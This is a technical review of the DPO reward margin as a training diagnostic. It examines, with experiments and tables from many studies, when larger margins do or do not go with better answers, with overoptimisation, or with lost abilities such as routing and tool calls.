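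Yuan's training script aborted any run whose smoothed margin passed 20. At $\beta = 0.5$ and with length-normalised margins, a margin of 20 would make the rejected tokens, as a geometric average, more than $10^{17}$ times less likely relative to the chosen ones. This threshold catches runs that have broken down, but it is far too high to catch ordinary overtraining, since Yuan's own runs ended at about 7.

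The margin also shows saturation. Once most training margins have passed about 4, the remaining updates come mainly from the pairs with lower margins, so this is a good time to check those pairs for wrong labels.

### Memorisation, and what happened with Zephyr

If a model is memorising its training pairs, the margin on those pairs keeps rising while the margin on held-out pairs stalls. Comparing the two is of little use during the first pass through the data, because the software computes each pair's margin before it updates the model on that pair. Unless the dataset contains near-duplicates, a first-pass training margin is therefore effectively a held-out margin. The two margins can diverge from the second pass on, because the model has already been trained on every pair.

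Some projects can't make the comparison. *StageWell* (2026), which trains models for supportive conversations in Chinese, holds out no pairs for its DPO stage. Its developers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and tracked the training loss and an evaluation metric. If the loss kept falling but the metric stopped improving, they relied on the metric.

A gap between the curves doesn't prove that the model's answers are getting worse. The Zephyr developers found that their 7-billion-parameter model had overfitted strongly after one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback and ranked its training pairs perfectly, but their best model came from three passes. The table combines results from their report. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 questions.

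| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One pass of SFT, one of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| One pass of SFT, three of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain came with the second and third passes, when training accuracy was no longer informative. The standard errors are only a little over 1 point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and also rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so the extra passes may have taught the model more about GPT-4's preferences without making its responses better. The developers also warn that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its outputs.

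The result also depended on the starting point, as longer DPO training lowered the scores of models that had gone through more than one pass of SFT. A developer who stopped at the first sign of memorisation would have missed the best Zephyr model, but always ignoring that sign would have made the other models worse.

### Pairs that differ in a superficial way

A held-out curve doesn't show every kind of false progress. If the chosen response is nearly always longer, a model can learn to favour length, and that preference works just as well on held-out pairs from the same source.

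A simple model in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) makes it possible to see how strongly such a feature can dominate. Describe each response by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, and let training multiply its probability under the reference model by $e^{v\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, then rescale. Here $v$ is the list of weights being learned. The rescaling term cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO, so the margin is

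$$m = \beta\, v\cdot\delta, \qquad \delta = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l).$$

Each gradient step on a pair moves $v$ in the direction of $\delta$, the difference in features. In a set of 100 pairs, every chosen response might be one unit longer than the rejected one and one unit better on another feature, which is different for each pair. The average difference is then 1 for length and 0.01 for each of the other features, so after one step on the whole set, length accounts for 99% of every pair's margin.

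A held-out pair with the same difference in length as a training pair gains almost as much margin, whatever its content. If its responses are equal in length, it gains nothing unless it shares another feature with the training pair. It therefore helps to split the held-out pairs by which response is longer and plot their margins separately. If the margin is large when the chosen response is longer and negative when it is shorter, the model has mostly learned about length. Yuan's tool-command pairs are a natural control for length, since the chosen and rejected responses both averaged about 7.5 words.

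Accuracy close to 100% within the first few dozen steps is also suspicious, because subtle differences in quality usually take longer to learn.

### How developers have used it

The margin's simplest use is as a sign that training worked. Chen and colleagues describe the rising accuracy and margin in Thomson's two DPO stages as "demonstrating effective preference learning". They also sampled answers to held-out tasks and found that the best of several attempts scored higher after DPO than before, for every number of attempts they tested.

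People also compare their curves with someone else's. In *Understand reward metrics*, a Hugging Face thread, NhatHoang2002 asked why a small practice run looked different from a published one. The chosen and rejected rewards both fell in the published run but rose in the practice run. The margin and accuracy went up in both runs, so those two curves would not have shown the difference.

In 2025, two research teams used margins to decide which checkpoint to keep. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) trained small language models with on-policy DPO. In each round, the current model generated 128 continuations of the word "The", forming 64 pairs. A second, fixed model selected the better continuation in each pair, and the trainer made 16 updates on these pairs.

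The margin on these fresh pairs grew and then fell sharply. By then the model was producing a few nearly identical sentences that the second model rated highly, a failure known as mode collapse. Cha and Cho kept the checkpoint with the largest margin, just before the fall.

The margin falls as the model's responses become more alike, because two identical responses have identical implicit rewards and therefore a margin of zero. This happens only when the pairs are freshly sampled from the model. In a fixed dataset, the chosen and rejected responses stay different however repetitive the model's own writing becomes, so the margin could keep rising even as the model loses variety. Even with fresh pairs, the margin peaks roughly when variety starts to disappear, which may not be when the answers are best.

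In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) studied how much each of nine parts of UltraFeedback contributes to a trained model. They trained on the parts one after another, mostly with IPO. For each part, they held back a quarter of the training pairs and kept the checkpoint that gave the largest share of those pairs a positive length-normalised margin. They broke ties by how much each checkpoint had improved on the reference model's accuracy, and used the average margin only if checkpoints were still tied. Counting positive margins suits IPO because IPO trains towards a fixed margin and penalises anything larger.

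The choice of checkpoint had lasting effects in this design because the selected model became both the starting point and the reference for the next part.

### From a larger margin to a better model

All these uses stop short of the claim that people often want to make, which is that the model with the larger margin gives better answers. That claim needs four premises:

1. A larger held-out margin means that the model fits the preferences better.
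2. A model that fits the preferences better has an implicit reward that ranks new responses better.
3. A better implicit reward makes a better policy, meaning a model that is more likely to produce good responses.
4. Success on the pairs in a dataset carries over to the text the model generates.

Each is plausible, and each can fail separately.

The mean margin can rise because of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, as in the earlier example, where a single margin of 9.0 raised the average of four pairs to 2.0. Such pairs also accounted for most of the fall in loss in the Pythia run that Chen, Malladi and colleagues followed. The rule that Tamine and colleagues used avoids this problem by counting each pair equally, but it ignores how confident the model is.

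*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) presents higher accuracy and larger margins on test pairs as signs of a more robust implicit reward model. This relies on a link between how well the model fits preference pairs and how well it judges new responses. The inference is reasonable for responses like those in the test set, but less reliable when the wording changes.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with those of explicit reward models, the separate scorers that RLHF uses. Both kinds started from the same language models, trained on the same pairs with the same loss, and differed only in how they computed the score. An explicit model applies one added layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit reward depends on the probability of each specific token.

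The implicit reward is sensitive to wording. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 10% and "Never" 10%. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probabilities become 76%, 17%, 2% and 6%. The margin between "Yes" and "No" has grown, but "Sure", which means the same as "Yes", has become less likely. "Sure" is still three times as likely as "Never", so training has not changed the model's preference between those two. In an explicit reward model, "Yes" and "Sure" would probably have similar representations, so raising the score of one would also raise the score of the other.

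Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses when the network's internal representations stay fixed. The implicit reward's accuracy remains at 50% on responses that never appeared in training, no matter how well the reward fits the training pairs. This is consistent with the persona experiment by Im and Li, in which margins on new statements rose with those on the training statements, because the answers to the new statements were the same few words used in training.

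The experiments trained whole networks. In one, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using four handwritten answers of each kind. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. This is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards had reversed. Because there were so few distinct answers, the result is more useful for showing that a reversal can happen than for estimating what usually happens.

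A larger test used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. It gave these average accuracies:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the premise, because its test pairs came from the same source as the training data. The second row fits the explanation less well, since rewording lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to wording too, because the held-out responses use different words from the training responses.

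When trained on mathematics, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly. On another set of mathematics pairs, the explicit models ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit models 51.5%. The implicit rewards of the two responses in that set still differed by about one standard deviation on average, so a large gap did not indicate that the model had ranked them correctly.

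The results in the table are mixed, because the implicit reward of the chat-trained models did 10 points better on unfamiliar subjects (last row). Nobody has explained why. Accuracy on held-out pairs is still a fair measure of how well the implicit reward ranks similar pairs, but it is a poor guide to how well it ranks pairs with different wording. The size of the margin adds little information beyond this accuracy.

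A model can rank good responses above bad ones without being able to generate good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where only the chosen route visited every point once and returned to its start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model never generated a valid route.

They also prove that, in general, an implicit reward can separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones by a margin $d$ while the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{d/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still need about 45 million attempts. The premise is more likely to hold when the reference model already produces good answers fairly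 often, as in ordinary conversation. Even so, in *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), settings with larger margins tended to have lower scores on logic tests.

The margin compares two given responses to each prompt, but the model may generate neither of them. On-policy pairs reduce this problem because the model wrote them recently, which is why the margin could reflect the collapse in Cha and Cho's experiment. With fixed pairs, the margin does not reveal likelihood displacement. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations for an agent that uses software tools and concluded that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to the right checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy.

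## Whether larger margins go with better answers

Researchers can test all four premises at once by training many models, having each one write answers, and checking whether the models with larger margins win more comparisons. Three studies from 2024 came close, using models that are now old, but none compared answer quality with the reward margin itself.

| Study | Quantity compared with answer quality | Models | Judge |
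|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues | Reward accuracy and loss | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | GPT-4 |
| Chen, Malladi and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4 |
| Shi and colleagues | Log-probability margin per token | Command R 7B and 35B | A reward model |

None of these is a perfect substitute for the reward margin. Reward accuracy ignores the margin's size, and a few badly misranked pairs can dominate the loss. The other two quantities leave out the reference model.

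### Win rate rises, then falls

Overoptimisation means a model keeps improving on the measure it is trained on while the quality that measure is meant to track stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues coined the term in research on RLHF, where the language model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would also lead to overoptimisation.

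In the Reddit summarisation runs of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased, with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. For the 1-billion-parameter models, it began to fall almost immediately. The win rate fell least with IPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

More surprisingly, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data when $\beta$ was small enough to let the model move far from the reference. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated pairs can't explain the decline.

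The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from the RLHF work:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the data. Since $R(0)=0$, it makes most sense to read $R$ as the gain over the starting model. The slope is $a - b - b\log d$, which puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$. The gain is back to zero at $\log d = a/b$, where $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence about 7.4 times. The exact shape deserves little weight, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted the win rates about as well.

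This formula doesn't include the reward margin. But the margin normally keeps growing throughout a run, so in these runs it almost certainly rose for a long stretch while the summaries got worse.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues took checkpoints from one pass of DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so a developer who waited for it to rise before stopping training would have stopped too late.

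The researchers also trained models with a modified loss that multiplied the reference model's term by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together more closely when the factor was large. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin too far damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. The results fit that idea, but the experiment doesn't separate this damage from other effects of moving away from the reference model.

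Shi and colleagues came closest to testing whether larger margins go with better answers. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each, and tracked the average log-probability per token of chosen and rejected responses in a validation set. To measure quality, they used a reward model to score each trained model's answers to 433 prompts and a competitor's answers to the same prompts, then passed the difference in scores through a sigmoid to get a "win probability". Unlike a win rate, this measure counts a narrow win for less than a clear one.

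The runs with the largest gaps between chosen and rejected responses did not have the highest win probabilities. Under DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with a falling win probability, especially after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the first pass over the 62,600 training pairs at 32 pairs per step. The best models also did not always combine likely chosen responses with unlikely rejected ones, so tracking the two likelihoods separately would not have reliably identified them. Shi and colleagues propose changes in the entropy of the model's predictions as a better warning sign.

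*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for DPO and compared it with RLHF. On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs improved as the KL divergence grew, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. In the RLHF run, where the model learned from its own answers, reward score and win rate rose together over the whole range tested.

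At low KL divergence from the reference model, before DPO began to decline, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same divergence. The comparison still supports the view that a training measure tracks quality for longer when it is computed on text the model currently writes. RLHF's reward score is computed this way, whereas DPO's accuracy is computed on fixed pairs.

Early in a run, while the model is still close to the reference model, a rising margin is most likely to indicate better answers. But the margin curve doesn't show where the win rate peaks.

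### Choosing between finished runs

Developers also have to choose which final model to keep from runs with different settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted reward accuracy against win rate for their checkpoints and found little or no correlation for DPO and the hinge loss. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Loss values predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

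The most thorough recent test is by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the Olmo 3 preference data, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the one with the best settings would beat the one with the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and the models with the worst settings scored below the SFT model they started from.

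They tested whether validation loss could be used to choose between configurations. The table gives the average rank correlation between validation loss and scores on four chat benchmarks. A value of 1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better score, and −1 would mean the reverse. The last column gives the correlation between two judges' rankings.

| Qwen3 size | Lower loss and chat scores | Agreement between judges |
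|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.47 | 0.95 |

In models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, a lower loss tended to go with better chat answers, but the relationship was too weak to use for choosing a model. On a scale where 0 is the best configuration on the chat benchmarks and 1 the worst, picking the configuration with the lowest loss at each size gave an average of 0.62. For the smallest model, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst one.

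One problem is that the DPO loss depends on $\beta$, so losses from runs with different values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked the learning rates separately for each $\beta$. The correlation with the average over their eleven benchmarks still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, though each ranking covers only a few runs.

The results apply less directly to the margin, because the mean margin and the loss can rise together on held-out pairs. A weak correlation between the loss and answer quality therefore doesn't prove a weak one for the margin. But the margin has the same problem with $\beta$ and gives less weight to confident mistakes than the loss does.

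### Why a better loss can mean a lower win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that the disagreement between training measures and win rates follows from the form of the loss, rather than from particular datasets. They say an objective has *win-rate correspondence* if every improvement in the objective also improves the win rate, and they show that DPO lacks this property for two separate reasons.

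One reason larger margins may not go with better answers is that the training pairs are fixed, so the loss can fall while the model moves probability to a response that appears in no pair. If judges greatly dislike that response, they prefer the starting model's answer in almost every comparison, even though the trained model has a lower loss.

Fresh pairs would close this gap, but the second reason would remain. One of Zhang and Ranganath's counterexamples has three possible responses, A, B and C. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 93%. Each training pair contains one response from the current model and one from the starting model, so the data always reflect what the current model writes. The table gives the loss, the mean reward margin and the win rate for three possible models in this setting, with $\beta = 1$.

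| Model | A | B | C | Loss | Mean reward margin | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| Model 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 1.32 | 69% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 90% | one in a billion | 3.45 | 2.09 | 54% |

Model 1 has the lowest loss, model 3 has the largest margin, and model 2 has the highest win rate. Model 2 writes the best response most often, but its training also made B much less likely relative to C. The loss penalises this heavily, but the win rate hardly changes because judges only slightly prefer B to C.

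Model 3 gets its large margin by making C almost impossible. Making C even rarer would increase the margin further but leave the win rate at 54%. DPO training would move away from model 3 because its loss is five times the starting value, but a developer choosing among these models by mean margin would pick it.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove a broader result about evaluations that respect which response judges prefer and weight each response by how often the model writes it. The only such evaluations are the win rate and versions of it that rescale the preference probabilities without changing their order. Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't weight responses by how often the model writes them, so a response it would almost never write counts as much as one it writes often. The proof concerns what one can conclude from preference data alone, so it doesn't show that judges prefer correct answers.

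Having the right objective doesn't guarantee a good model. In experiments with Pythia 2.8B, RLHF, which optimises a regularised form of win rate, fell well short of the win rates predicted by theory, apparently because it is hard to optimise. DPO with strong regularisation matched its predicted win rate. Among 18 variants of direct win-rate optimisation, each tried at several strengths of regularisation, a lower training loss went with a higher test win rate, as one would expect when the loss is built from the win rate itself.

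### Experiments that recorded the margin

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) recorded reward margins and tested the finished models on the same kind of task. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 2,302 GSM8K training questions that it had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Both responses in each DPO pair were therefore correct, so the model learned to prefer one correct solution to another.

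They ranked the solutions in several ways. In one version, the model itself compared them, and in another, a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, did. A third version used no judge and ranked low-entropy solutions higher, meaning those where the model had been most certain of each token. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on the GSM8K test questions.

| Source of the ranking | Reward margin during training | Accuracy |
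|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 67.8% |
| The model itself | Near zero | 69.3% |
| Low entropy | Highest | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | In between, rising steadily | 75.5% |

The weakest of the three DPO runs also ranks last by margin. The model's own rankings tended to disagree slightly with those of Qwen3-30B, so its pairs probably contained little that was consistent enough to learn, and the margin stayed flat. But ranking by margin puts the other two runs in the wrong order, even though they differ by more than 4 percentage points. Low-entropy solutions may be easier for a model to tell apart by its own token probabilities than solutions that differ in quality.

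Hiss and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for each method, trying values from 0.1 to 5, so the three margin curves may not share a scale. They also compared the methods on only one small model.

Their second experiment is easier to interpret because it follows changes within each run. The task was long addition and subtraction, and every pair contrasted a correct solution with an incorrect one. In one run, the researchers picked both solutions at random. In the other, they used the model's own judgments to pick the best correct solution and the worst incorrect one. Margins grew throughout both runs, and the margin curves didn't show when accuracy stopped improving, which happened halfway through the run with random pairs and three-quarters of the way through the other. Final accuracy was 29.6% with random pairs and 34.9% with selected pairs.

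The same problem can appear when the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, as in much of the Olmo 3 data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares response pairs from one fixed pair of models with those from a more varied mixture, keeping the prompts and the underlying difference in quality the same. The reward margins and accuracies differed substantially. The paper's explanation is that a fixed pair of models leaves consistent traces of which model wrote each response, so the model being trained can increase its margin by learning those traces without getting better at the task.

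In the most extreme case, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to use on-policy DPO to teach a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. The margin reached 1.0 and the training accuracy almost 100%, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests.

If $\beta$ was 0.1, this margin, which the developers called perfect, means only that the refusal became about 22,000 times more likely relative to the compliant answer. A model that started out a million times more likely to comply would still comply. The developers similarly explain that a model's output depends heavily on its first token, and that this model had a strong tendency to begin by complying.

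### Training for a larger margin

Some losses let the developer set a target margin. Varying that target is closer to an experiment than comparing the margins that training happens to produce. Meng and colleagues varied SimPO's target margin $\gamma$. As they raised it, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

*$\xi$-DPO* reports a similar trade-off for its own target, which it sets from the starting model's gaps between chosen and rejected responses. A target at the 99.9th percentile of those gaps worked for one Mistral dataset and one Llama 3 dataset, but it corresponded to a margin of 0.45 for the first and 0.90 for the second. On another Llama 3 dataset, where the gaps were small, raising the target to the 99.9th percentile sharply reduced performance and led to repetitive text. On Mistral data with larger gaps, lowering the target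 to the 95th percentile also reduced performance. The same margin can therefore be too large for one dataset and too small for another.

The results most favourable to larger margins come from Chittepu and colleagues, who added required margins to DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A constant margin of 1 gave a win rate of 56% against plain DPO. A margin equal to the difference between the annotators' grades for the two responses gave 60%, but a rescaled version of those differences gave only 51%. Requiring a larger margin can therefore help, and it seems to help most when the margin reflects how much better the chosen response is. The low win rate for the rescaled version shows that the margin's size also matters.

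### Judges, length and chance

Most of these conclusions rely on model judges, which have known biases. If a judge's preferences differed from those of the people or models who labelled the training pairs, a fine-tuned model could learn the labels accurately and still lose comparisons.

Zhang and Ranganath ruled out a mismatch between labels and judge in their experiments by having one model relabel all the training pairs and then using the same model as the judge. DPO with weak regularisation still fell short of its expected win rate, so training can go wrong without such a mismatch. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model judge the same answers. The two judges ranked configurations almost identically at every size except the smallest, where the answers may have been too similar in quality to rank. This agreement makes a quirk of one judge an unlikely explanation, but it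 doesn't rule out a bias that both share.

Length is the most obvious shared bias. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with an added penalty that discourages the model from exploiting length. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may even have made the decline worse. They also found that the length of a model's own summaries predicted their implicit rewards best in the smallest model and in models that had moved only a little from the reference. Length therefore seems to be an easy feature that models pick up early, so some of the early rise in win rate could reflect longer answers.

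Chance is harder to rule out for individual results. A win rate based on 500 responses, as in Chen, Malladi and colleagues' experiment, has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and two training runs with identical settings can also produce different results. The rise and fall of the win rate is more reliable than any single number because it appeared with three loss functions on Reddit summaries and again on Anthropic's dialogues.

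*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeated the summarisation test with three random seeds and a fixed reward model as the judge. Over two passes through the data, existing methods stopped improving early. The paper's own method, which reweights the training pairs to correct for the model's drift, kept improving or held steady later in training. It also kept the model much closer to the reference model.

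## Margins and abilities the preference pairs do not test

A preference dataset covers only a small part of what a model can do, but training on it changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on. The margin is computed only on the preference pairs, so it can't show whether training has damaged those abilities. Detecting damage requires separate tests, and few researchers have run them while also recording the margin.

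### Three tasks in one training run

The most careful test comes from Yuan's runs on company filings, with Qwen3.5-4B, eight random seeds, length-normalised DPO and an SFT retention term. At several points in each run, the model answered 160 questions on each of three tasks:

- *Extraction*: read a passage written like a company filing and return the stock ticker, section and filing date.
- *Tool calls*: write a command in JSON, a structured text format, that calls the right tool with the right arguments.
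- *Routing*: classify a query by replying with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

The training pairs were mainly long analytical answers, with some tool calls. None involved extraction or routing. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight seeds, with margins computed in 4-bit precision, as in training.

| Checkpoint | Margin | Extraction | Tool calls | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
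| Before DPO | 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Step 20 | 0.75 | 98.8% | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Margin 1 | 1.09 | 99.5% | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| Margin 3 | 3.12 | 98.8% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Margin 5 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 93.0% | 62.6% |
| Step 180 (final) | 6.73 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |

By the end, extraction had lost 0.55 points, tool calls 3.5 and routing 30. But the losses did not grow steadily with the margin. Routing and tool calls were both at their worst at margin 3. As the margin then more than doubled, routing regained 5 of the 35 points it had lost, and tool calls regained 6 points. Some of the early loss may be unrelated to the margin, because Yuan started at the full learning rate with no warm-up, and routing had already lost almost 9 points by step 20.

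The partial recovery in routing is less reassuring than it looks because the model increasingly chose the wrong label from the list. At margin 3, about 20% of the answers were invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which have the right style but are not on the list. That share fell to 11% by the end, while the share of answers with a valid but wrong label rose from 15% at step 20 to 26%. Final routing accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across seeds, so a single run could have given a very different impression.

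### Testing whether an ability survived

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out zero change. If they don't, the ability may have survived, or the test may have been too small to detect a loss. Yuan instead used an equivalence test (two one-sided tests, or TOST), which checks whether the data rule out a change in accuracy of at least 5 points. Passing requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie between −5 and +5 points.

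Yuan calculated one interval from the variation between seeds and another from the variation between questions, and required both to pass. At least seven of the eight seeds also had to stay within 5 points individually.

| Task | Change | Interval from seeds | Interval from questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calls | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
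| Routing | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

Tool calls narrowly failed the test because the losses clustered on a few questions, which widened the second interval. The data are consistent with a loss of more than 5 points but don't prove one. The 5-point limit is a judgement, but Yuan set it before running six of the eight seeds, and those six alone give the same three results.

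### A scoring error that looked like a collapse

In a pilot run, extraction also seemed to collapse. At margin 3, the model scored 55.0% under exact matching, but it had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Yuan changed the scorer to accept both forms before the main experiment, and the same checkpoint then scored 98.1%. Across all eight seeds, the correction raised the average at margin 3 from 61.6% to 98.8%.

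The corrected score better measures whether the model can find the information, but a program that accepted only the exact form "Item 1" would have rejected about 37% of the answers at margin 3 and 9% at the end. Formatting problems were worst around margin 3 in both routing and extraction, but the model's ability to give the right answer fell substantially only in routing.

### What the experiment leaves open about the cause

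At least 96% of the margin at every checkpoint came from rejected responses becoming less likely. The chosen responses stayed almost as likely as they were at the start, so there was almost no negative chosen reward, which *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* treats as a warning sign. Keeping the chosen responses likely did not prevent routing from getting worse.

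The experiment can't establish that suppressing the rejected responses caused the loss, because the retention term also trained the model on long analytical answers at every step, which could itself have weakened its tendency to reply with a single label. Distinguishing these explanations would require one control run without the retention term and another with only that term. Yuan ran neither, and lists the first as future work. Yuan also considered holding the margin fixed during training, but dropped the idea because it would also change the total optimisation pressure.

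It is also unclear why routing suffered so much more than extraction. Yuan suggests this happened because routing's one-label answers are least like the long answers that dominate the pairs. Extraction may have benefited from familiar material, since at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned a company and section that also appeared in the filings used to create the pairs. SFT may also have taught routing and tool calls, but not the extraction format, through the same small adapter that DPO continued to train, so DPO may have overwritten what the adapter had recently learned. Three tasks are too few to choose between these explanations.

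The probabilities help explain why some accuracy losses stayed small, since a fall in the correct answer's probability changes what the model writes only if another answer becomes more likely. In 16-bit, the correct answer's average log-probability per token fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. For extraction, the log-probabilities of incorrect alternatives fell two to three and a half times as far, so the correct answer increased its lead. Tool calls lost only 3.5 points of accuracy, although the correct answer's log-probability fell almost as much as it did for routing.

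### Within one run and across several

One can compare margins with abilities by following a single model through training or by comparing finished models from different runs. Within a run, the margin grows with the number of updates, so an ability can decline because of longer training rather than because of the margin itself. Across runs, a setting such as β can affect both the ability and the margin.

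The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In Yuan's experiment, routing accuracy fell by 30 points as the average margin rose from zero to about 7. Across the eight seeds, however, final margin and final routing accuracy had a correlation of about +0.39. The seed with the lowest routing accuracy had the second-smallest margin, and the seed with the highest had the second-largest. With only eight runs, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the runs with the largest margins lost the most routing accuracy.

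### Thirteen values of β

The best-known evidence that larger margins go with weaker reasoning comes from comparing finished models. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen trained three models of about 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the original model and lasted 200 steps. Pollanen measured logic with three fixed problems, two syllogisms and an ordering task. The score was the average log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, computed without having the models write answers.

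Across the 13 settings, the correlation between margin and logic score was −0.91 for LLaMA-2-7B and +0.27 for Mistral-7B, but Mistral's margin correlated negatively with scores on tests of formatting (−0.70) and negation (−0.64). Pollanen concludes that choosing a model by its margin can favour one with impaired reasoning. The warning is reasonable, but the −0.91 correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

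The strongest correlation comes from LLaMA, whose logic score hardly changed across the sweep; Pollanen describes it as "frozen". This is possible because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The 13 settings also lie along a single scale, β, and any two quantities that change steadily with β will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The reported p-value of less than 0.0001 therefore makes the result look more certain than it is.

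The logic score is fragile. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62 on the three problems, so the average was slightly positive despite two failures. Across five Mistral runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in random seed, the score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, close to the highest average in the sweep, +0.16. The paper also contrasts a peak in GSM8K accuracy at β = 0.02 with a "strongly negative" logic score, but its table gives −0.02 at that setting.

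### What the reported margin may contain

Pollanen calls the margin the "optimized proxy" but gives no formula for it. If *The Viscosity of Logic* uses the standard definition, which multiplies the shift in the log-probability margin by β, then a margin of 1.4 at β = 0.0005 means a shift of 1.4/0.0005, or 2,800 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). For 300-token responses, that is more than 9 nats per token, which is extreme after 200 steps but not impossible. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports a log-probability margin of 1,540 after 2,000 steps of DPO at β = 0.1.

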